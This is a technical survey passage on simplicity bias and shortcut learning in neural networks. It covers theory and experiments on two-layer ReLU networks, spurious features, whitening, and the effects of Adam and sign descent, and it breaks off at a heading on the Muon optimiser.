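Failing to fit the data perfectly can be useful when the targets are noisy. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) studies regression data whose targets are a linear function β·x plus noise. If the number of examples is at least of order d³ log d in d dimensions, then with high probability a network with small starting weights converges to the difference of two ReLU neurons pointing in nearly opposite directions, instead of fitting the noise. One neuron is the least-squares fit to the examples with β·x ≥ 0 and the other is the fit to the rest, so the network is almost linear.

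The optimisation threshold is the number of examples at which training stops reaching a perfect fit. With few examples, there can be many extremal vectors (of order 2ⁿ for n perpendicular inputs), so the neurons may keep enough different directions to fit every example. As the number of examples grows, the extremal vectors concentrate around those of the whole population, which are often few. The proof assumes that the input distribution is symmetric, has nearly equal variance in every direction and contains no inputs close to perpendicular to β, a condition that rules out ordinary Gaussian inputs.

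### Larger starting weights

With larger starting weights and a wide hidden layer, individual neurons barely change direction, but the network as a whole can still behave like a linear model of the inputs early in training. Hu and colleagues proved this linear behavior for such two-layer networks in 2020 and extended the result to deeper and convolutional networks. Their theorem requires data whose coordinates are independent after some linear transformation.

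The reason is easiest to see for ReLU neurons with random weights. In high dimensions, most pairs of inputs x and x′ are nearly perpendicular, so a random neuron is active on both with a probability of about 1/4. When a gradient step on x updates the input weights, the output on x′ therefore changes by an amount nearly proportional to x·x′, as in a linear readout. Updating the output weights adds an equal term, plus a constant. The combined readout therefore moves along the average label-signed input, although individual neurons still point in all directions.

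In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2024), Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues apply this result to shortcuts. Each input is the sum of a reliable vector set by the class, a spurious vector and noise. The reliable and spurious vectors are all perpendicular to one another. They use squared loss and require the numbers of examples and neurons to grow somewhat faster than the dimension d.

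Early in training, the spurious vector's contribution to the output is proportional to its squared length times the difference in how often it appears in the two classes. For a fixed length, the contribution therefore grows linearly with the correlation between the spurious vector and the label. When the classes are equally common, the ratio of this contribution to the reliable vector's is the same as in the first step of a linear readout.

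A second theorem concerns a later time, of order d log d divided by the learning rate, when the linear model has converged. By then the noise in each feature matters, as it does for the Fisher direction. Let R be the standard deviation of a feature's noise divided by the feature's length. If minority examples make up a vanishing share of the data, the reliable feature contributes at most about √2 · R_spurious / R_reliable to the model's output on a majority example. With R_spurious = 0.05 and R_reliable = 0.5, the bound is 0.14, while the target output is 1 or −1.

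Yang and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on handwritten digits whose colours mostly matched their class. Up to the second pass through the data, colour almost completely determined the network's output. Digits with an unusual colour therefore had clearly different outputs from those with the usual colour, so it is possible to find these minority examples early in training without group labels.

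### How small should the starting weights be?

Very small starting weights do not always give the best classifier. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, varied a constant that multiplies the network's output, which has essentially the same effect as changing the starting scale. For one image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, reducing the multiplier from 1 to 1/16 raised the best test accuracy from 53.6% to 59.8%. Reducing it further lowered the accuracy. They found an optimal multiplier, below which accuracy fell, in every network and dataset they tried.

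They explain the decline with a theorem about ReLU neurons and two round Gaussian classes. Their bound on the angle between a neuron and its class's sample mean shrinks like the square root of the starting scale. The sample mean differs from the true mean by chance, so a neuron that aligns with it too closely also picks up its error. They call this over-alignment. Larger starting weights let the readout move further from the sample mean, which allows more over-fitting.

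This explanation is less convincing than the experiments. The over-alignment term measures the error of the best direction within a given angle of the sample mean. A wider angle may include a better direction, but training won't necessarily find it. For balanced round classes, the earlier result that infinite ridge regularisation works best even suggests that it is better to stay with the sample's mean difference. Yeom and colleagues found an intermediate optimum in a simulation of their Gaussian model, but the one in the image classifiers may have a different cause.

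The table lists the main assumptions behind these results.

| Source and result | Starting weights | Activation | Data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues: modes in sequence | Small, with a separate hidden direction for each mode | Linear | Whitened inputs | Squared |
| Zhang and colleagues: strongest mode grows first | Small, random | Linear | Modes of different strengths | Squared |
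| Maennel and colleagues: finitely many functions | Tending to zero | ReLU | General | Squared or logistic |
| *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*: maximum-margin linear classifier | Sufficiently small | Leaky ReLU | Separable and symmetric | Logistic |
| Tsoy and Konstantinov: only the strongest directions matter | Tending to zero | Smoothed ReLU | General, odd dimension | Logistic |
| Boursier and Flammarion: early alignment | Below a threshold that does not depend on width | ReLU or leaky ReLU | General, if G has no saddle points | Squared or logistic |
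| Boursier and Flammarion: no perfect fit | Below a threshold that does not depend on width | ReLU | Three specially placed points | Squared |
| Boursier and Flammarion: optimisation threshold | Small, at most of order 1/d | ReLU | Many examples, linear target plus noise | Squared |
| Yeom and colleagues: over-alignment | Small, of varying scale | ReLU | Two round Gaussians, with a sample whose classes are well separated | Logistic |
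| Yang and colleagues: linear growth of a spurious feature | Ordinary random weights, wide network | ReLU and most other common functions | Perpendicular features plus noise | Squared |

All of these results are about networks with one hidden layer. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied the best direction for leaving the saddle at zero in deep ReLU networks with small starting weights. They proved that, in that direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ's weight matrix is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which is a factor of 2 at layer 16. This is much weaker than the near-complete alignment in two-layer networks, and it covers only the first saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof for all of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. The theorems also assume plain gradient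 descent or gradient flow, whereas optimisers such as Adam and Muon rescale the updates and can change which directions grow first.

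## When does a simple feature suppress a more complex one?

A neural network, unlike a linear readout, can use features that need a curved boundary. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets that contain both a feature of this kind and one that needs only a straight boundary, to test which one a network uses.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" measures a feature's complexity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. On the paper's linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one piece is enough. On a k-slab coordinate, the two classes occupy k alternating intervals, so the boundary needs k − 1 pieces.

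### Networks that ignore a perfect feature

The main dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 independent 5-slab coordinates, each of which predicts the label perfectly. To see which coordinates a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffle the values of some of them across examples. They then measure how well the network's scores rank positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random.

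Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced this measure to 0.50. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates left it at 1.00 and hardly changed the scores. The result was the same with 249 slab coordinates and 2,000 hidden neurons. Networks trained without the linear coordinate, on the same number of examples, reached 100% accuracy from the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

A nonlinear feature can also suppress a more complex one. In another dataset, the networks used a single 5-slab coordinate and none of the 7-slab ones.

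Shah and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles, pairing a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. Four standard convolutional networks classified the pairs perfectly. Shuffling the digits made their predictions random, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect, although one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on this task, networks do respond to the vehicles if one treats the networks' top-ranked spectral components as their most important features. A network may therefore contain information that it does not use in its predictions.

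The preference can also lower accuracy on data like the training set. In one experiment, 10% of the examples had a linear coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1, where it carried no information about the label. The linear coordinate could give at most 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab coordinate still gave 100%. Fully connected networks reached 94.0% to 94.9% on test data, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Shuffling the slab coordinates barely changed this accuracy.

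But their training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, so they must have fitted most of the ambiguous training examples individually. This resembles the linear readouts that rely on a shortcut and use noise to fit a minority of examples.

### A head start that grows with dimension

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem for a simplified dataset with d coordinates. One coordinate is linear, with values ±1. Another is a 3-slab coordinate, where one class is at 0 and the other at ±1. The other d − 2 coordinates are Gaussian noise. The theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network with only its input weights trained, using the hinge loss. The number of training examples is between roughly d² and a higher power of d. After a constant number of steps, the test error is tiny, and the weights on the linear coordinate are about √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, up to logarithmic factors.

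The factor √d comes from the first gradient step. For the linear coordinate, the value times the label is always 1, and about half the examples activate a given neuron, so the neuron's weight on that coordinate gets an average pull of 1/2. For the slab coordinate, the values +1 and −1 cancel unless the neuron is active more often on one than on the other. A random neuron with weights w responds only slightly to any single coordinate, so the pull is about 0.2·w₂/|w|, where w₂ is its weight on the slab. The ratio w₂/|w| is typically 1/√d, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, so the slab gets a pull of about 0.002, compared with 0.5 for the linear coordinate.

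By the end of the period the theorem covers, the linear coordinate alone gives almost every example a margin close to 1. The hinge loss is flat for margins above 1, so almost no gradient remains for learning the slab. The logistic loss never becomes flat, so with that loss the linear coordinate's early advantage does not determine where training ends.

### When the largest margin ignores the complex feature

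Morwani and colleagues answer this question for infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks with small starting weights. They rely on Chizat and Bach's theorem that if gradient flow on the logistic loss converges, it converges to the network that maximizes the smallest margin for a fixed total size of the weights.

In their data, the coordinates are independent given the label. The first coordinate is at least γ for positive examples and at most −γ for negative ones. Every other coordinate can be 0 in the negative class and either +1 or −1 in the positive class, and at least one of them also separates the classes perfectly. If γ is at least 1, the maximum-margin network depends only on the first coordinate, however many others there are, so training for longer would never make the network use the complex features.

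A simplified argument explains why adding complex features doesn't help. Suppose one network reads only the linear coordinate and has smallest margin m₁, while another of the same total weight reads only a complex coordinate and has smallest margin m₂. Because the coordinates are independent, some examples are hard for both networks. A mixture that gives a share s of the weight to the first therefore has a smallest margin of s·m₁ + (1 − s)·m₂. This is largest when all the weight goes to the network with the larger margin. (The full proof must also rule out neurons that combine several coordinates.)

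The condition on γ matters because the features' scale can decide whether the simple one permanently suppresses the complex one, even when both predict the label perfectly. With γ = 1, the linear network has a margin of 0.35 in Morwani and colleagues' normalisation. If a complex coordinate takes values close to 0 and ±1, three groups of neurons can use it to classify with a margin of about 0.1. For γ below 1, the best linear-only margin is γ/(2√(1 + γ²)), which falls below 0.1 when γ is less than about 0.2. The maximum-margin network must then use a complex coordinate.

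Shah and colleagues describe reliance on one coordinate as a loss of margin, which they define as the distance an input must move before its predicted class changes. A classifier that averages over all d features can have a margin of order √d, because an adversary would have to change many coordinates. Morwani and colleagues instead define margin as the output for a given size of weights. Maximizing either margin gives the same direction for a linear readout, but can give different classifiers for a ReLU network.

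Morwani and colleagues prove a narrower result for larger starting weights, where the features of a wide network barely change during training. In their data, the first coordinate is ±γ, and every other coordinate is 0 in the negative class and ±1 in the positive class. If γ is between 7 and a small multiple of √d, and d is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier's predictions depend only on the first coordinate.

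### How few directions a network uses

Morwani and colleagues tested whether a network trained on real images relies on only a few directions in its input. They trained a two-layer network on the 2,048 outputs of a ResNet-50 network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and found a few directions in these outputs that seemed to determine the two-layer network's predictions. They then combined the outputs for two images, taking the components along these directions from one image and the remaining components from the other. Finally, they trained another network without access to these directions.

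The table gives the results for small starting weights. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Directions chosen | Predictions changed by swapping the other directions | Predictions changed by swapping the chosen directions | Accuracy of first network | Accuracy without the chosen directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two-class version | 1 | 6% | 47% | 93.4% | 91.4% |
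| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 12% | 90% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| Water birds and land birds | 3 | 7% | 36% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| Digits and vehicles | 1 | 5% | 45% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet | 150 | 13% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

In most of these datasets, the unused directions contain nearly as much information about the label as the chosen ones. But this is weaker evidence that a simple feature suppressed a complex one, because a two-class linear readout depends on a single direction by construction and would also pass the swapping test. The leftover information could also be linear. In an earlier version of the paper, Morwani and colleagues plotted the boundaries for two of the datasets. The second network's boundary was more curved, which suggests that at least some of the leftover information was nonlinear.

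Swapping the other directions still changed the networks' output scores by 16% to 39% of their size, even though most predicted labels stayed the same.

### An XOR signal and a linear shortcut

In these theorems, the simple feature always predicts the label correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar instead study a linear shortcut that sometimes predicts the wrong label, alongside a reliable signal that is the XOR of two coordinates. They train both layers of a ReLU network together by SGD on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch at every step.

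Each input has d coordinates equal to +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, so it is positive when the first two coordinates differ. Neither of these coordinates is correlated with the label on its own. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which disagrees with the label in a minority share λ of the examples. The other coordinates are noise. The starting weights have scale θ and the learning rate is η.

Training begins with a very short phase of sign alignment. A neuron can contribute usefully through the shortcut only if its weight on the shortcut has the same sign as its output weight, which is true of only about half the neurons at the start. The correlation between the shortcut and the label pushes each neuron's shortcut weight towards the right sign by about ηθ per step. Because these weights start with a size of only about θ/√d, all the signs match after roughly √(log d / d)/η steps.

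The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. Each step adds an amount of order η(|w_sp| + θ), where w_sp is a neuron's weight on the shortcut. The neuron's component along the XOR signal, w_sig, grows by at most an amount of order

η|w_sig| + ηθ/√d,

apart from logarithmic factors in the second term. The shortcut therefore has a head start of order √d, as the linear coordinate does in Shah and colleagues' theorem. It does not suppress the signal yet. After about (log log d)/η steps, the network's prediction on almost every input is simply the sign of the shortcut.

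Suppression starts in the third phase, which takes up most of training. Majority examples now have a margin close to m, the average square of the shortcut weights, and minority examples have a margin close to −m. As m grows, the majority's residual weights shrink like e^(−m). The bound on the signal's growth rate shrinks in the same way, apart from a factor that increases with the shortcut weights. The shortcut also grows more slowly, at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^m) − λ, but it keeps growing as long as this difference is positive.

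The proof therefore requires the minority to be rare. By the end of the run, m has reached about log log d, so e^(−m) has fallen to about 1/log d. If λ is much smaller than 1/log d, the minority's total pull stays too weak to stop the shortcut from growing.

LaBonte and Muthukumar's Theorem 3.2 combines these phases. It requires λ ≪ 1/log d, a small learning rate, small starting weights, a sufficiently wide network and large batches. After at most about (log d)/η steps, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C,

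- accuracy on the majority is at least 1 − d^(−C),
- accuracy on the minority is at most d^(−C).

As d grows, the first tends to 1 and the second to 0. The number of steps is about what the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut, up to a log log d factor for some starting scales.

The theorem is about a particular stopping time, so it doesn't prove that the network would never learn XOR. The condition on λ becomes stricter very slowly as the dimension grows. 1/log d is 0.14 for d = 1,000 and 0.07 for d = 1,000,000. In a simulation with d = 100 and a 10% minority, the shortcut weights kept growing and the signal stayed small.

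### What happens when the minority does not vanish

If λ is held constant as d grows, the shortcut stops growing when m reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.20 for a 10% minority. In simulations with larger minorities, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the shortcut weights grew and then shrank. Several neurons began to learn XOR around step 500, while others kept the shortcut, so it did not disappear. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

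They do not have a full proof for this case, but they analyse a simplified model with one neuron. When the shortcut has settled, majority examples have residual weight λ and minority examples have residual weight 1 − λ. Multiplying each by its group's share gives λ(1 − λ) for both, so the average residual weight is 2λ(1 − λ). The signal then grows exponentially at the rate

2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ).

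At a small constant λ, the signal grows slowly but still overtakes the shortcut. This estimate may be optimistic because the model uses an upper bound on the signal's growth in place of its actual growth.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, find the same reduction for more complex signals. They study parities, which are products of several ±1 coordinates. XOR is a parity of two coordinates. If part of the network has learned the best possible prediction from the shortcut and the rest still has an output close to zero, the gradient for the reliable feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the shortcut. They write λ for the majority's share, but using the minority's share gives the same result. The factor is 0.84 with a 30% minority, 0.36 with 10% and 0.04 with 1%.

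This agrees qualitatively with their experiments. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on fresh examples and measured how long it took to learn the reliable feature. Increasing the shortcut's correlation made little difference up to a threshold, then sharply increased the learning time. Shortcuts of lower degree, meaning products of fewer coordinates, caused longer delays. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the reliable feature slowed learning substantially.

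The lower the shortcut's degree, the larger its advantage at the start of training. Qiu and colleagues' formula for the first gradient puts this advantage at order n^((c−s)/2) for a shortcut of degree s and a reliable parity of degree c in n dimensions, with the correlation strength held fixed. A linear shortcut (s = 1) and an XOR signal (c = 2) would give √n, which agrees with the other two analyses, although the formal lemma covers only even degrees.

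Qiu and colleagues also found that networks kept the shortcut after learning the reliable feature. Let a and b be the contributions of the reliable feature and the shortcut to the margin. Majority examples then have margin a + b and minority examples have margin a − b. For a fixed a, the loss is smallest when

(1 − λ)/(1 + e^(a+b)) = λ/(1 + e^(a−b)).

With a 10% minority, the best b is 2.20 at a = 0, 1.28 at a = 2 and 1.11 at a = 5. Qiu and colleagues state that b goes to zero as a goes to infinity, but the equation gives a limit of ½ log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 1.10 here. The shortcut's contribution settles at the same level in the linear four-point problem. Learning the complex feature perfectly therefore makes the network rely relatively less on the shortcut but doesn't remove the shortcut's contribution.

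Networks do not always learn the shortcut before the reliable feature. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, in which a low-degree term helps the network learn the next one. For example, a degree-3 staircase is the sign of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. When both features were staircases, the network learned them at the same time, one degree after another, and its errors did not clearly identify the minority at any stage.

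### More data instead of more training

The previous experiments used fresh examples at every step, so longer training also meant more data. Marty and colleagues vary the amount of data directly and train each network until it stops improving. In their compression account, a simple shortcut takes few bits to describe, but its errors mean that each label takes more bits to encode on average. If the complex feature takes ΔL more bits to describe and saves Δh bits per label, it gives a shorter total description once the number of examples exceeds ΔL/Δh.

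One test of this used handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was at least 5. In one case, the digit's shape always predicted the label, while its colour agreed with the label in 75% of examples. Colour alone leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If the shape took 1,000 more bits to describe than the colour, the switch from colour to shape would come at about 1,230 examples. If the colour were right 99% of the time, it would leave only 0.08 bits of uncertainty per label, and the switch would come at about 12,400 examples.

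As the dataset grew, networks with two hidden layers gradually shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across many versions of the task, including some with a different complex feature.

For this test, Marty and colleagues measured each feature's description length by training networks on that feature alone and adding up their extra loss on new examples before they learned it. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. This makes the agreement less surprising, because the theory predicts a network's preference from how quickly the same kind of network learns each feature alone. The agreement still suggests that competition between the features did not greatly delay the switch once each network had trained until it stopped improving.

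More data can make a network less reliable. In a second scenario, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Each image also had a column of pixels containing one of 100 random patterns, which showed how colour and label were related in that image. Memorising the patterns gave perfect predictions in training but would fail with new patterns. At intermediate dataset sizes, simplicity bias protected networks from this misleading, more complex feature, and they relied mostly on the digit. With more data, they switched to the patterns.

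### Delay or permanent suppression

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends largely on the share of examples on which the simple feature fails. The table compares three estimates of this share's effect. The second column gives Qiu and colleagues' factor. The third uses LaBonte and Muthukumar's one-neuron model with a signal that starts at 0.001, and measures time as the number of steps times the learning rate. The fourth applies Marty and colleagues' formula to a complex feature that takes 1,000 extra bits to describe and is always right.

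| Share on which the simple feature fails | Gradient left for the complex feature | Time until the complex feature overtakes | Examples needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 18 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 4% | 84 | 12,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 571 | 88,000 |
| 0 | None | Never | Never |

For a small share λ, the last two columns are both roughly proportional to 1/(λ log(1/λ)), even though one counts training time and the other counts examples. In each of the three accounts, any constant share of failures gives a finite delay, but the delay grows without limit as the share goes to zero, so it can exceed any realistic training run if failures are rare enough.

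On a finite dataset, the delay can become permanent suppression, because the network may memorise the examples that the simple feature misclassifies. Those examples then have small residual weights and contribute little to the gradient for learning the complex feature. This is a plausible explanation for why Shah and colleagues' networks stayed at 95% test accuracy even though the slab features predicted the label perfectly.

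The compression account is another possible explanation. The slabs would save only about 0.1 bits per label in that experiment, so the switch could require up to ten times as many examples as learning the slabs alone. Training on a much larger sample would help distinguish the two explanations. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a related failure in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Because of their strong simplicity bias, Transformers fail to learn some specially constructed datasets of Boolean functions from noisy data.

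If the simple feature never fails, no example favours the complex one over it. The "never" in the last row assumes that the simple feature has already removed all the gradient, but under the logistic loss a little always remains. For a wide network with small starting weights, the eventual outcome therefore depends on which feature gives the larger margin for the same total weight. With Morwani and colleagues' data and γ ≥ 1, this is the linear feature, so the suppression is permanent. If the linear gap is small enough, the maximum-margin network also uses a complex feature, and the early preference for the linear one could in principle be temporary.

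## What changes the direction that gradient descent prefers?

Gradient descent depends on the coordinates in which the inputs are recorded. Suppose we replace every input x by Ax, for some invertible matrix A, and train a readout v on the new inputs. Its score is v·(Ax) = (Aᵀv)·x, so it makes the same predictions as w = Aᵀv does on the original inputs. A gradient step adds s times the average of Az/(1 + e^m) to v, so it changes w by

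s · AᵀA · (average over examples of z / (1 + e^m)).

In the original coordinates, A multiplies the gradient by AᵀA. If A multiplies one feature by c and leaves the others unchanged, it multiplies that feature's entry in the gradient by c². Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres therefore makes its contribution to the score grow 10,000 times as fast early in training, although the same classifiers are available in both units.

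### Whitening the inputs

Whitening sets A = M^(−1/2), where M is the second-moment matrix of the inputs (their covariance matrix, if they have mean zero). Then AᵀA = M⁻¹, so the first step from zero points along M⁻¹z̄. For balanced classes with opposite means, this is the Fisher direction. In the two-Gaussian example, training with whitening therefore starts in the direction that training without it reaches only in the limit.

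Whitening also stops gradient descent from using the shortcut in the four-point problem, where the reliable coordinate equals the label and a shortcut of scale 3 agrees with the label 90% of the time. If some w₀ gives every example a margin of exactly 1, then y = w₀·x for every example, so z̄ = Mw₀ and M⁻¹z̄ = w₀. The first step after whitening is therefore along w₀, which here is the reliable coordinate. All examples then keep equal margins and equal residual weights, so the direction of w stays the same throughout training.

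Holstege and colleagues show what whitening does to the maximum-margin direction. The ordinary problem is to find the shortest w that gives every example a margin of at least 1. In whitened coordinates, the inputs become M^(−1/2)x and the readout becomes v = M^(1/2)w, which leaves every margin unchanged. The squared length of w becomes

|w|² = vᵀM⁻¹v = Σ v_k²/λ_k,

where v_k is the component of v along the kth eigenvector of M and λ_k is the variance there. The ordinary problem thus divides the cost of using a direction by its variance. With λ = 100, a given component of v costs a hundredth of what it costs with λ = 1. Weight decay has the same preference, because it penalises the same quantity.

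Training on whitened inputs minimises |v|² instead, which makes every direction equally expensive. Since |v|² = wᵀMw is the average squared margin, the problem becomes

minimise the average of m², with m ≥ 1 for every example.

Any margin above 1 now adds to the loss, so the solution gives every example a margin of exactly 1 whenever some readout can.

The classifier w can give every example the same margin and still rely on the shortcut. In the earlier geometric-skew example, with label-signed inputs (0.5, 1) and (2, −1), the ordinary maximum-margin solution already gives both examples a margin of 1. If these are the only inputs, whitening doesn't change the solution, so w still relies on the shortcut.

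### More coordinates than examples

Holstege and colleagues prove a theorem about data with one reliable coordinate, one shortcut of scale B, and q = ψn coordinates of pure noise, where n is the number of examples and ψ > 1. The reliable coordinate and the shortcut (before scaling) each have Gaussian noise of variance σ².

With so many coordinates, the whitened inputs are perpendicular to one another, except for a small effect from centring. Multiplying each input by its label and adding up the results therefore gives a readout with the same margin on every example. No shorter readout has as large an average margin, so this readout solves the maximum-margin problem. Gradient descent on whitened inputs therefore starts in its final direction.

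The theorem gives the limit of this readout as n grows with ψ and the total noise variance fixed. If the shortcut agrees with the label with probability p, and ρ = 2p − 1, then

reliable contribution = (1 + σ² − ρ²)/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²),

shortcut contribution = ρσ²/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²).

B has dropped out. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the contributions are 0.97 and 0.02.

These limits can be far from what a real sample gives. The proof drops a term that vanishes as n grows, and keeping it has the same effect as adding

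V(ψ − 1)/(ψn)

to the variance of each of the two informative coordinates before solving for their weights, where V is the total noise variance. In the paper's simulation, n = 1,000, B = 5 and V = 400. With ψ = 2 the extra variance is 0.2, the contributions become about 0.64 and 0.28, and accuracy on new minority examples is roughly 93%.

Whitening also amplifies noise when the number of coordinates is close to the number of examples. By chance, some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by that variance makes them look important. By the theorem, the noise in a new example's score has standard deviation 0.099/√(ψ − 1) for σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9. This is 0.1 at ψ = 2 but 1.0 at ψ = 1.01, where the noise is as large as the signal and the readout misclassifies about one new example in six.

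In the simulations, whitening with the raw sample covariance did badly when q was equal to n, so Holstege and colleagues mostly use a shrinkage estimator, which keeps the eigenvectors of the sample covariance but adjusts each eigenvalue. With this estimator, accuracy was nearly perfect even in the worst group when q was below n. For larger q, whitening still clearly outperformed ordinary logistic regression.

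Holstege and colleagues also tested linear readouts on the final-layer features of trained networks, without using group labels to train or tune the readouts. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on the water-bird task and also helped on the CelebA hair-colour task. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The shortcut there is negation words, which are more common in contradictions. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a model may need it to do the task.

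Standardisation, a weaker alternative to whitening, divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation. It leaves correlations between coordinates in place, and its effect depends on the choice of coordinates. On the water-bird task it scored 23.6 points below whitening and about 10 points below no preprocessing.

### Sign descent and Adam

Changing the optimiser can change the preferred direction, even when the inputs stay the same. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. On the first step, this ratio is the gradient divided by its absolute value, so every weight moves up or down by exactly the learning rate. Without the running averages, every step has this form, and the method is called sign descent.

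Sign descent therefore moves a weight just as far for a small gradient as for a large one. In the (3, 1) case, where both coordinates always occur together, it increases the weak weight as fast as it would if the strong coordinate were absent. The strong coordinate still contributes three times as much to the score because its values are three times as large. Rescaling a feature by c multiplies its early contribution by c under sign descent and by c² under gradient descent.

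On separable data, the direction each method approaches depends on how it measures the size of w. Gradient descent approaches the direction that maximises the smallest margin when w is scaled to length one. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that Adam instead approaches the direction that maximises the smallest margin when w is scaled so that its largest absolute weight is one. The table compares the methods on three earlier examples.

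| Method | Size of w that defines the margin | Two Gaussians: first step | Four points: shortcut ÷ reliable contribution, first step | (3, 1) case: strong ÷ weak contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Length | 18°, 86.6% accurate | 7.2 | 9 |
| The same, standardised inputs | Length, after multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation | 78°, 97.9% | 0.8 | 1 |
| The same, whitened inputs | Root mean square of the scores | 85°, 98.7% | 0 | 9 |
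| Sign descent | Largest single weight | 45°, 90.6% | 3 | 3 |

Whitening does nothing in the (3, 1) case because the inputs vary along only one direction, so there is no second variance to equalise.

Results for neural networks conflict on which margin these methods maximise. Vasudeva and colleagues cite one analysis in which sign descent maximises the largest-weight margin and another in which it behaves like gradient descent. The results probably differ because practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, the method divides them all by nearly the same number, so the updates are nearly proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent.

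### Adam in two-layer networks

Vasudeva and colleagues study a dataset in which the best boundary between the classes is curved. The negative class is one Gaussian cluster, and the positive class is two, one above the other. In one example, the negative cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0), the positive clusters are centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. The first coordinate alone separates the classes well, but the second adds information because only positive examples have values far from zero there.

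Gradient flow on the input weights of a two-layer ReLU network provably aligns every neuron with (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the data form round clusters that are far enough apart. This gives the straight boundary x₁ = 0. A neuron with a positive output weight turns until it responds equally to both positive clusters, and the clusters' second coordinates then cancel.

Sign descent takes a full step in the second coordinate however small the remaining gradient there is. A neuron with a positive output weight that starts pointing slightly upwards therefore moves up as well as right and ends along (1, 1), while one that starts pointing slightly downwards ends along (1, −1). Neurons with negative output weights alternate between steps up and down and settle along (−1, 0). Together, these neurons produce the bent boundary 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0.

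In the example, the straight boundary misclassifies 0.62% of new points and the bent one about 0.07%. The difference matches the gap of 0.55 percentage points that Vasudeva and colleagues report for Adam with running averages. So gradient descent loses little accuracy here by ignoring the second coordinate, unless the test data differ from the training data.

The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss of −m, which gives every example the same weight in the gradient however large its margin becomes. This separates the optimiser's effect from gradient starvation. Adam still learned a bent boundary with logistic loss and 5,000 examples, but the boundary was less bent when each step used only 50 examples.

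They compared Adam with SGD on four real-data benchmarks. The only new one is CivilComments, where the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups. The table gives the mean and spread over four runs.

| Benchmark | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam | Average, SGD | Average, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 | 85.7% | 86.3% |
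| CelebA | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 | 73.0% | 83.7% |

The differences on the two image tasks are within the noise. On CivilComments, SGD was also more than 10 points worse on average, so it may simply have trained the language model badly. MultiNLI is the best evidence in the table, because the averages are close but the worst-group gap is 13 points.

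Clearer evidence comes from a version of Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images in which the vehicle always determined the label and the digit agreed with the label in 95% of the training examples. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. After Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer on balanced data, it rose to 71.0% with SGD and 84.7% with Adam. The network trained with Adam had therefore learned more about the vehicles, but before retraining its predictions still mostly followed the digits.

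Adam does not always help. In a two-dimensional task from *Gradient Starvation*, a small gap along the horizontal axis separates two curved classes. A network trained with gradient descent used only that axis, and switching to Adam did not make it learn the curved boundary.

### Muon

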